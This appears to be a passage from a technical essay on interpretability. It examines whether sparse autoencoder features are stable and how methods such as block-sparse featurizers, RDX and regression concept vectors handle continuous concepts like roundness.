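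However, the width of that range isn't a simple test for separate concepts. O'Mahony and colleagues merged whichever groups would least increase the variation within clusters. If we apply this rule to evenly spaced points on a line, and they merge neatly into pairs, fours and so on, the last two clusters persist until the threshold is 2.8 times as high as when they formed, even though there is no gap between them. Drawing a new sample of images and checking whether the boundary stays in the same place would be more informative.

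People found the resulting groups coherent. Eight participants looked at sets of images and picked out the one intruder from another concept every time. They also agreed with the suggested labels 97 per cent of the time. But a "nearly circular" group and an "oval" group could pass the same tests wherever we put the boundary between them.

### Comparing two models without a dictionary

Kondapaneni and colleagues designed Representational Difference Explanations (RDX) partly to avoid matching one model's concepts with another's. The method starts from the distances between images within each of the two models.

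1. Pass the same images through both models. For each image, rank all the others by their distance from it in each model. The nearest has rank 1.
2. For each pair of images, let a be the rank in model A and b the rank in model B, and compute G = tanh(γ(a − b)/min(a, b)). The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and γ is a constant, usually 0.05 or 0.1. G is negative if the pair is closer in A.
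3. Convert G to an affinity, e^(−5G), which is large for pairs that only A places close together. Average the two directions of each pair.
4. Use spectral clustering, which looks for groups with high affinity inside them and low affinity between them. Discard the group with the lowest average affinity.
5. From each remaining group, choose an image and the neighbours with which it has the highest total affinity, and show them as a grid of nine.

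Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to close neighbours. With γ set to 0.1, a pair with ranks 1 and 101 has a G of almost −1 and an affinity of about 148. A pair with ranks 500 and 600 is also 100 places apart, but its G is only −0.02 and its affinity is 1.1.

The researchers scored each grid by its binary success rate, the share of its pairs that are closer in model A than in model B. They compared RDX with SAEs, clustering, non-negative matrix factorisation and principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation.

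In some tests of RDX, the difference between the two representations was known in advance. One test compared a normal digit classifier with one trained to call every 5 a 3. RDX scored 80 per cent in one direction and 82 in the other, and its grids showed the expected mixing of 3s and 5s. Another test compared a description of birds by 112 concepts with the same description after "spotted wing" was removed. RDX showed that the reduced description mixed birds with and without spots. Matrix factorisation produced nearly identical grids for the two descriptions, and those grids had nothing to do with spots.

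In other tests, the researchers did not know beforehand how the models differed. When they compared DINOv2 with its predecessor DINO on pictures of primates, RDX found groups of tan gibbons and of gibbons with white chin fur that were compact only in DINOv2. RDX scored higher than every baseline in both kinds of test. It kept its advantage when the researchers first removed differences due only to a change of coordinates, by applying a linear map that made one model's activations as similar as possible to the other's.

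The comparison favours RDX. The score is higher for pairs that are close in only one model, which RDX is designed to find, while dictionary methods are designed to describe each model separately. Kondapaneni and colleagues also chose γ by its effect on the same score. Their SAEs had only three or five features, one for each grid, so they don't show what SAEs with thousands of features can do. A high score also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. A variant of RDX scored 86 and 88 per cent on the altered digits, but in one direction two of its three grids were unrelated to the known difference.

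RDX has an advantage for graded concepts because it compares the models before introducing any boundaries, which it does only in the clustering step. If two models arranged the same shapes evenly by circularity, the ranks would agree and every G would be zero, even if SAEs had split one model's range into thirds and the other's into quarters. The user still chooses the number of groups for the clustering, which would return that many even if the models were identical. None of the tests varied a graded property, so they don't show how RDX would present a difference in roundness.

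### Rare features, training and correlated concepts

Continuity is only one of several possible reasons why features fail to repeat, and the best evidence about the others comes from language models. Rarity may be one, because an SAE has fewer examples of rare features to learn from. In GPT-2, unstable features were active for 0.18 per cent of tokens on average and stable ones for 0.44 per cent. In Pythia, the most frequent features had counterparts in all eight other SAEs and the least frequent had none. Between these extremes, however, many unmatched features were active more often than the shared ones.

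A narrow tile of a common, continuous concept can also be hard to distinguish from a feature for a rare concept, because both are rarely active. If 24 tiles cover a circle evenly, each is active for only a twenty-fourth of the concept's occurrences.

Another possible cause is the way SAEs learn. In the preprint of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attribute the disagreement to the shape of the loss function, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve). Longer training increased the agreement between their SAEs. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features also fell at first, but levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. A continuum could create many equally good solutions, because rotating the tiles on an even circle doesn't change the loss. But SAEs stuck in poor solutions could produce the same share of unstable features.

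The type of SAE makes a large difference, as shown by these results from Gerasimov and colleagues for one layer of GPT-2. Features count as stable if they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and unstable if they reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variation explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
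| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The TopK SAE with 80 active features and the JumpReLU SAE explain the same amount of variation, but the TopK SAE has three times as many unstable features. The network and its concepts are the same, so continuity alone can't account for the difference, though it could contribute. Michaud and colleagues found that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stopped tiling artificial manifolds when the distance from the origin varied, but TopK SAEs may keep tiling them.

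Correlated concepts could also make features differ between runs. If most round objects in the training images are also shiny, one run might learn a single "round and shiny" feature and another might learn two separate features. Absorption would have a similar effect, but Paulo and Belrose doubt that it is the main reason their SAEs differ between seeds, because absorption becomes more common with longer training and fewer active features, whereas the overlap between seeds increased under both conditions.

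A true hierarchy of concepts could also lower the agreement between runs, if one run learned a feature for "dog" and another learned features for individual breeds. The boundaries between breeds would still be real, and two runs that both learned breeds should find the same boundaries.

### How to single out continuity

To show that continuity is the cause, an experiment has to vary only continuity. Researchers could render one set of shapes whose circularity varies continuously from 0.5 to 1.0, and a second set with only five circularity values over the same range. Both sets would have the same number of images and the same mix of sizes, colours and contrasts. The researchers could then pass both sets through the same vision network, train many SAEs on each set of activations, and record the circularity at which each feature switches on and off.

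If continuity is the cause, the boundaries should vary between runs for the first set and consistently fall in the gaps for the second. Variation from the other causes should respond to different changes.

| Possible cause | What should make separate runs agree |
|---|---|
| Rare features | More images of the concept |
| Poor solutions in training | Longer training, or keeping only the runs with the lowest loss |
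| Correlated concepts | Varying roundness independently of every other property |
| Continuity | Gaps in the range of roundness |

If several SAEs reach the same lowest loss with boundaries in different places, several sets of cuts fit the data equally well, and the difference is not a training failure. The atoms for roundness should then span the same small space in every run. On a range with two ends, different seeds might give the same boundaries even if the data have no gaps, so the experiment should use several dictionary widths and check whether the boundaries move with the width.

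The result would depend on how the network stores roundness. If it stores roundness along a straight line, Dorrell's theory predicts one or two features at any width, so there would be few boundaries to compare. None of the experiments on seeds or sizes described here recorded where features switch on and off along a controlled visual property. They show that SAE features often fail to repeat, but not how much of this is due to continuity.

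### Useful but conventional cuts

Boundaries can be useful even if nothing in the network fixes them. The spectrum has no gap between green and blue, and languages differ in how many colours they name and where one ends and the next begins. People can still use "green" to say which traffic light is on. In their preprint, Paulo and Belrose similarly describe finding features as a search for "useful ways of cutting up the activation space into categories". Leask and colleagues likewise recommend trying several dictionary sizes. Researchers could also choose between sizes by description length, which measures how compactly each dictionary encodes the activations.

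A feature for circularity above 0.83 might likewise reveal that a network relies on nearly circular outlines to recognise coins, and this finding would hardly change if the boundary were at 0.80. But the claim that the network has three roundness features would be false for the next dictionary, which would have a different number.

Colour names also work because speakers of a language share them, while the boundaries between features differ with every new SAE. Researchers could agree on one shared dictionary for each network. Gerasimov and colleagues built a candidate by pooling the features of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the features most likely to reappear in new SAEs, and briefly training the result. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. The training made some of its features less likely to reappear, which suggests that unstable features help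 with reconstruction.

A shared dictionary for one network would not make it comparable with another network, because their activation spaces have different axes. For roundness, it would be safer to bin the test shapes by their measured circularity and use the same bins for both networks. The bin boundaries would still be set by convention, but a difference between the results could no longer come from where each dictionary placed them.

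## Methods whose features have several dimensions

Another way to deal with arbitrary boundaries is to let a feature consist of several directions that switch on and off together. One feature could then cover a whole curved range, with no boundaries inside it. Fel and colleagues at Goodfire designed the block-sparse featurizer (BSF) for this purpose, and it produced the curve block in InceptionV1 and the lighting blocks in DINOv3.

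### How a block-sparse featurizer works

A BSF reconstructs activations as an SAE does, but its dictionary consists of G blocks of b directions each. It processes an activation in four steps.

1. The encoder computes b numbers for every block, the block's coordinates. They can be negative, unlike the strengths in an SAE.
2. The norm of a block is the length of its list of coordinates. For the coordinates (3, 4), it is 5.
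3. The BSF keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets all other coordinates to zero.
4. The decoder multiplies each remaining coordinate by its direction and adds up the results.

Training minimises the reconstruction error. Suppose k is 1 and two blocks have the coordinates (3, 4) and (0, 4.5). The BSF keeps the first block because its norm is larger (5 versus 4.5), even though the second block has the largest single coordinate. If b is 1, each block is one direction, and the method reduces to a TopK SAE that also allows negative strengths.

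Fel and colleagues interpret the norm as how strongly a concept is present and the position within the block as which version of the concept is present. A block can therefore distinguish a faint circle from a clear half-round shape, which a single strength value cannot do.

But the two readings aren't always separate. In the two-dimensional feature for roundness described earlier, a clear circle has a norm of 1 and an equally clear half-round shape has a norm of 0.71, so the norm depends on roundness as well as clarity. The norm measures presence alone only if the network stores roundness as an angle, at a constant distance from the origin. In the lighting block, the norm followed the amount of light, so it measured the value rather than presence.

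### Why the penalty counts blocks

The method follows from a model of the data. Fel and colleagues take the additive mixture of manifolds from Bhalla and colleagues, add noise, and assume that each manifold fits into a flat space of b dimensions. They also assume that each block is active with probability p. If a block is active, its coordinates are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius R. The most probable code z for an activation x then minimises

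½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

where D is the dictionary. Activating a block has a fixed cost, but moving around inside it costs nothing because every position is equally likely in advance. An ordinary sparsity penalty charges for each active direction instead, which is why it favours tiling.

The derivation gives λ = σ² log(V(1 − p)/p), where σ² is the noise variance and V is the volume of the ball. V depends on the units in which we measure activations, so the argument supports counting blocks more strongly than it supports any particular value of λ. The derivation also assumes the main point in dispute, that the network's concepts occupy small separate groups of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues argued that every SAE design presupposes a geometry, and so does a BSF.

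Fel and colleagues built three variants.

- The vanilla BSF learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the k largest blocks.
- The Grassmannian BSF requires the directions within a block to be at right angles. Its encoder reuses the decoder's directions, scaled by one learned number.
- The group lasso BSF has no fixed k. It subtracts a learned threshold from each block's norm, removes blocks that fall below zero, and penalises the sum of the norms during training.

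The threshold in the group lasso variant shortens a block's contribution without changing its direction. With a threshold of 1, the coordinates (3, 4) become (2.4, 3.2). An SAE's penalty tends to shrink each coordinate separately. Subtracting 1 from each would give (2, 3) and change the angle from 53 to 56 degrees, which would distort a concept stored as an angle.

### Recovering known manifolds

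Fel and colleagues first tested the three variants on artificial data. They placed 128 factors at random in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and half were circles, spheres, helices and other shapes with two or three dimensions. Each data point was the sum of four points, each from a different factor, with no noise added. By my count from the dimensions the paper lists, the factors need about 237 directions in total, more than the 128 available, so they have to overlap. This makes the test harder than the one with 48 manifolds.

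For each factor, the team found the block whose activity best predicted whether the factor was present. They measured R², the share of the factor's variation that this block alone reconstructed. The three variants scored between 0.93 and 0.97. An ideal method, given which factors were present and which dimensions they occupied, scored 0.99. A TopK SAE scored about 0.53, even though the team let it use as many atoms for each factor as the factor had dimensions.

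An SAE that recovered every line segment perfectly and none of the other shapes would score 0.50. We therefore can't tell from the average whether the SAE failed only on the curved factors or did moderately well on everything.

The test shows that a BSF can find blocks when the data consist of blocks and the settings closely match the data. The vanilla BSF had four active blocks, the true number of factors in each sum. Each block had four dimensions, enough for any of the shapes, and there were twice as many blocks as factors. The team picked the best settings from a sweep, which is possible only when the true factors are known.

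### Counting the bits

In a real network, we can't find the right block size by comparing reconstructions, because larger blocks always rebuild activations better. Fel and colleagues therefore asked how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. To choose the accuracy, they rounded DINOv3 activations more and more coarsely and measured how well simple classifiers trained on the originals still worked. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly fell until 20 per cent of the variation was lost, while for depth estimation the limit was about 10 per cent.

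The description has four parts: which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error, and a share of the bits needed to encode the dictionary. Grouping saves the most bits in the first part. Suppose a dictionary has 24 directions, of which six are active. If any six can be active together, there are 134,596 possibilities, and identifying one takes 17 bits. If the directions form eight blocks of three and two blocks are active, there are 28 possibilities, and identifying one takes 4.8 bits. Both codes also include six coordinates.

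The difference is larger at a realistic scale. Specifying which 48 of 24,576 directions are active takes about 497 bits, while specifying which 16 of 8,192 blocks are active, with three directions per block, takes about 164 bits.

On DINOv3, with the 20 per cent loss, the Grassmannian BSF gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. It needed fewer bits than the one-dimensional version for every dictionary width and number of active blocks tested. The vanilla variant did best with one to three dimensions, so single directions sometimes matched or beat blocks. Fel and colleagues say that the minima are shallow and that we should trust the direction of the effect more than any particular size.

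The published curves also don't isolate how much grouping saves. Each curve fixes the numbers of blocks and active blocks while b changes, so naming the active blocks takes the same amount of information at every point. Going from b = 1 to b = 3 triples the number of coordinates and reduces the remaining error. Comparing a BSF and an SAE with the same total number of directions and the same number of active coordinates, as in the counts above, is more informative.

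A short description also does not show that a concept is curved. The formula for the description length of the coordinates uses only their variances, so points on a circle of radius 1 have the same description length as points spread over a disc with the same variances. The result is evidence that activations use low-dimensional groups of directions, whatever shape the activations trace within those groups.

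### How many dimensions a block uses

A block with more dimensions than its concept needs can leave some unused. Fel and colleagues measured this with the stable rank, which in its usual form is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 for a block that uses one direction and 16 for a block that uses 16 equally. In DINOv3, the average settled between two and four even when the blocks had 16 dimensions. Fel and colleagues conclude that DINOv3's concepts are roughly three-dimensional on average.

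However, stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. In the curve block, the first harmonic carries 59 per cent of the variance. If each harmonic has its own plane and uses both directions equally, the strongest direction carries 29.5 per cent. The stable rank is then about 3.4, even though the first four harmonics occupy eight dimensions. So a representation with a stable rank of three may curve through many more dimensions.

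The paper's other measures support the same conclusion. One of them, the effective rank, gives more weight to weak directions and, for blocks of 16, is roughly 10 for the Grassmannian and vanilla variants but under 3 for the group lasso variant. All three variants describe the same network, so the difference must come from the method. It is reasonable to say that most of the variance lies in two to four dimensions, but this doesn't establish how many dimensions a concept has.

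Two further tests compared blocks with single directions on photographs. In the first, the team looked for the feature that best detected each ImageNet class, and blocks beat single directions by a margin that grew with b. But the team used the class labels to fit a direction inside each block, and a larger block gives that fit more freedom. The second test measured how smoothly a feature's activity varied between neighbouring patches. With 64 active blocks, the activity maps for b = 4 were about five times smoother than those for b = 1. We would expect this if blocks capture continuous concepts as single features, but merging unrelated features that are active on adjacent patches would also smooth the maps.

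### Steering inside a block

The tests on DINOv3 show how activations are arranged, but not what effect they have. To test whether position within a block affects a model's output, Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian BSF on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a text-to-image model. They found a block for pretzels, prompted the model for a picture of a pretzel, and held the block at a chosen position during four generation steps. Different positions gave pretzels with different twists and knots.

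They then fitted a flexible grid to the positions that a block takes on real inputs and generated one image for each point on the grid. Neighbouring points gave similar images. In a plain-language account of the work, Fel and colleagues report that a hat's brim angle, crown shape and orientation varied smoothly across one grid, and that the milk pattern, spoon position and cup design changed across a grid of coffee pictures.

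This is the best evidence that variation inside a block affects what a network does, but it consists of example images, with no score and no matching set of SAE images. The team argues that staying within the block's usual range keeps the images realistic, but didn't measure whether it does.

The images also show that a block can contain much more than one graded property. According to the paper, the axes of the grids have no clear meaning. If brim angle and crown shape change together, the block represents hats without splitting them into separate features, but it doesn't provide a feature for brim angle. Similarly, roundness might be one of several properties in a block for plates.

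### Choices that remain with the analyst

A BSF removes the boundaries inside a block, but the researcher still chooses the number of blocks, their size and how many may be active. The best block size in DINOv3 shrank as the dictionary grew, and Fel and colleagues explain that a wider dictionary can cover one concept with several small blocks. Feature splitting can therefore still occur across blocks.

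The axes inside a block are arbitrary, because rotating the block's directions and changing the coordinates to match leaves its contributions and norms unchanged. Fel and colleagues therefore apply principal component analysis to the block's contributions and use the directions of greatest variance as axes, rather than interpreting the coordinates that training happens to produce. This makes the axes repeatable, but the direction of greatest variance need not correspond to roundness. If roundness and size varied equally in a plane, the choice of axes would depend on small chance differences in the data.

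A block may also merge separate concepts. Putting concepts that often occur together in one block reduces the number of active blocks, so "round" and "shiny" might share a block if most round objects in the training images are shiny. Concepts that never occur together can also share a block without increasing the number of active blocks. For example, cat faces and car fronts could lie along different directions in one block of 16 dimensions. Training even favors such merging if the dictionary has fewer blocks than the network has concepts. The artificial test had more blocks than concepts, so it didn't include this condition.

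One DINOv3 block covers both cabbages and cauliflowers, and images synthesised for points along a path through it change smoothly from leaves to florets. It is hard to tell whether the block represents one continuous concept of a vegetable's texture or two neighbouring concepts with a path between them. The number of real patches in the middle of the path would be more informative than the synthesised images, which can fill a gap that real patches leave empty. The test for reducible features by Engels and colleagues also applies here.

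Fel and colleagues do not report how often the same blocks reappear when training starts from a different seed, so it is unclear whether changing the unit has also made the features stable. Goodfire and its collaborators, who designed the method, ran all the tests on the artificial data, DINOv3 and SDXL, though they have published their code.

### Whether a block is monosemantic

If one meaning is a single value, a block is further from being monosemantic than an SAE feature, because it covers more values by design. If one meaning is a single variable, whether a block is monosemantic depends on the block. The curve block comes close, because the orientation of an artificial curve determines its position in the block. The hat block is not monosemantic, because at least three properties vary within it.

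Most of the published blocks fit the third meaning best. "Pretzel" and "hat" are categories, and each block's coordinates describe variation within its category. Under this meaning, a BSF keeps together a concept that an SAE might split, but the category still needs an outer boundary. The BSF sets this boundary by activating only the k blocks with the largest norms. An oval plate could therefore drop out of a "round things" block because other blocks have larger norms for that patch, rather than because the plate is too oval.

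For roundness, we want a block that is active for many kinds of object and has one direction or curve that tracks roundness. The block could also contain other properties. A block that represents both cats and cars would be polysemantic, but less troublesome than a polysemantic neuron, because the position in the block would show which meaning applied.

### Grouping SAE features after training

Researchers who already have an SAE can try to reassemble the pieces. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model assigns each pattern of active features a probability proportional to

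exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active on its own. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they avoid each other, after allowing for all the other features.

For two features alone, J is a quarter of the logarithm of P₁₁P₀₀/(P₁₀P₀₁), where P₁₁ is the probability that both are active, P₁₀ that only the first is, and so on. Suppose each is active for 10 per cent of inputs. If they are independent, both are active for 1 per cent, and J is 0. If both are active for 8 per cent, as two coordinates of one compactly captured manifold might be, J is about 1.3. If both are active for only 0.1 per cent, as neighbouring tiles might be, J is about −0.6.

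Bhalla and colleagues treat strong couplings between features, positive or negative, as evidence of a shared manifold. In the test with 48 known manifolds, groups of features found this way matched the true manifolds, even where the SAE had not captured them compactly. In Llama, they took the three best features for each of three concepts (colours, days of the week and temperature) and compared five measures of how features are related. The Ising couplings separated the three groups most clearly, along with a much simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. The similarity of the atoms' directions did not separate them.

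In Llama, the method also found a group that nobody had looked for, related to uncertainty and measurement error in scientific texts. But the test covered only nine chosen features, and the simpler measure did about as well on it. The team calls recovery after training "possible but unreliable" because many SAE features respond to parts of several manifolds.

In vision, negative couplings could be especially hard to interpret. Features that tile a range of roundness exclude each other, but so do features for sky and fur, which seldom appear in the same patch. Detecting negative couplings between narrow tiles also takes a lot of data. Two independent features that are each active in one patch in a thousand coincide in about one in a million, so it takes several million patches to show that two such tiles coincide less often than independent features would.

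### Regions instead of directions

Other methods begin with places in activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activations of language models into regions with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). Most of the team is at Tel Aviv University, with one co-author from Goodfire. Each region has a centre μ and a few local directions W, and the model describes an activation as

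x = μ + Wz + noise

where z gives the position relative to the centre. The centre says roughly what the input is about, and z describes how it varies. One region in Llama covers films, and its local directions separate genres.

The team trained models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions and ten local directions in each. In steering tests, moving an activation towards a region's centre worked better than using SAE features in most settings. This supports regions as useful units, but a concept can still be split across several neighbouring regions, as emotions were. Models with more regions also had narrower ones, particularly in Gemma, so tiling occurs here too. As in a BSF, the local axes can rotate freely.

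An MFA also assumes that each activation comes from one region, so, like clustering, it needs a separate region for every combination of concepts. On the artificial data, which consist of sums, Fel and colleagues measured an R² of 0.38 for MFA. When they kept its local directions but added up several regions, the score rose to 0.88. This shows how much the assumption matters, though the data were built to suit the BSF.

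Fel and colleagues ran the same test on SMixAE, a 2026 method by Francel for language models. SMixAE passes each activation through a set of small units, each with several dimensions, and keeps the most active units. It scored 0.71, which rose to 0.85 after they allowed negative coordinates and selected units separately for each input.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues prove in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* that the best solutions of their alternative to the SAE recover some kinds of data that lie on a union of manifolds. Each point in a union belongs to one of the manifolds, so this guarantee doesn't cover sums of points from different manifolds either.

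### Landmarks and the limits of decomposition

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that vision models form representations by adding together points from several regions. The team trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2 and found patterns that fit poorly with the view that features are independent, nearly perpendicular directions. Fel also leads the BSF work, so this isn't independent evidence, although most of the team was at Harvard and other institutions.

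"Into the Rabbit Hull" suggests that a patch's activation is a sum of weighted averages. Each average mixes a few landmarks of one kind, such as animals, colours or textures, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. An activation might combine "mostly rabbit", "brown" and "fluffy". This fits how transformers compute, because each attention head, which gathers information from other patches, outputs such an average, and the layer adds up the heads' outputs.

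Landmarks suit roundness well. If "circle" and "square" are landmarks, a rounded square lies between them, and its degree of roundness is the weight on "circle". This weight can't exceed 1, so the scale has a maximum, as circularity does. If roundness were represented by a direction instead, its strength could exceed that of a perfect circle.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary. Straight lines between two activations tend to leave the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stay in it. Averages of about ten landmarks per image reconstructed the patches at least as well as the SAE did. But this comparison favours the landmarks, because they are fitted to a single image while the SAE's dictionary has to serve all images.

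*Into the Rabbit Hull* also describes a mathematical problem for any method that splits sums of regions, including the BSF. The same set of activations can be the sum of different collections of regions. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of three line segments, but also of a triangle and the same triangle upside down. From the hexagon alone, we can't tell whether the network has three properties with two ends each or two properties with three landmarks each.

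Sparsity can resolve this, because if one concept is often absent, the activations without it reveal the geometry of the others. This helps explain how the BSFs could recover the artificial factors. Properties of shape are harder because they are rarely absent. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and the outputs of individual heads as well as the final activations.

An older proposal, the "polytope lens" introduced by Black, Sharkey and colleagues in 2022, defines regions by which neurons are active. In a network with ReLU, every neuron is either on or off for a given input. All inputs with the same on/off pattern lie in one flat-sided region, or polytope, inside which the network computes a single linear function. The boundaries between polytopes don't depend on an analyst's settings, but there are far too many polytopes to treat each one as a concept. Fifty neurons allow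 up to 2⁵⁰ patterns, about a million billion. A series of shapes from square to circle could also cross many boundaries without any noticeable change in what the network does.

### Fitting a direction to a measurement

If we already know which graded property we want, we can start from measurements. A regression concept vector is the direction that best predicts a measured quantity, such as the circularity of cell nuclei in microscope images. The researcher measures the nuclei, records the activation h for each image, and fits the formula

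circularity ≈ w · h + c

where w is a list of fitted weights and c a constant. The direction of w is the concept vector. This feature has one meaning in the sense of one variable, and the researcher knows which variable it is. The price is that the method finds only properties someone has thought to measure, and that circularity and the elongation-based measure of roundness can give different vectors.

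A single direction can work even for a concept that a network represents along a curve. If a network stores a property evenly along a quarter of a circle, the best linear formula predicts its value with an R² of 0.999. For a property that runs all the way round the circle, such as curve orientation, the R² for predicting the angle is only 0.61. Fitting one direction to the sine of the angle and another to the cosine solves this problem, and the two directions together form a supervised block.

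A good fit doesn't show that the network is organised around the measured property, since Kutluozen and colleagues also recovered variables from an untrained network. Fitting circularity inside a BSF block would be a stricter test. DINOv3's activations have 768 numbers, but a three-dimensional block gives the formula only three weights and a constant, so a good fit is much less likely to occur by chance. If a block chosen using coins and plates also predicted the circularity of leaves and cell nuclei, it would be a single feature for roundness, and the formula would give the degree of roundness.
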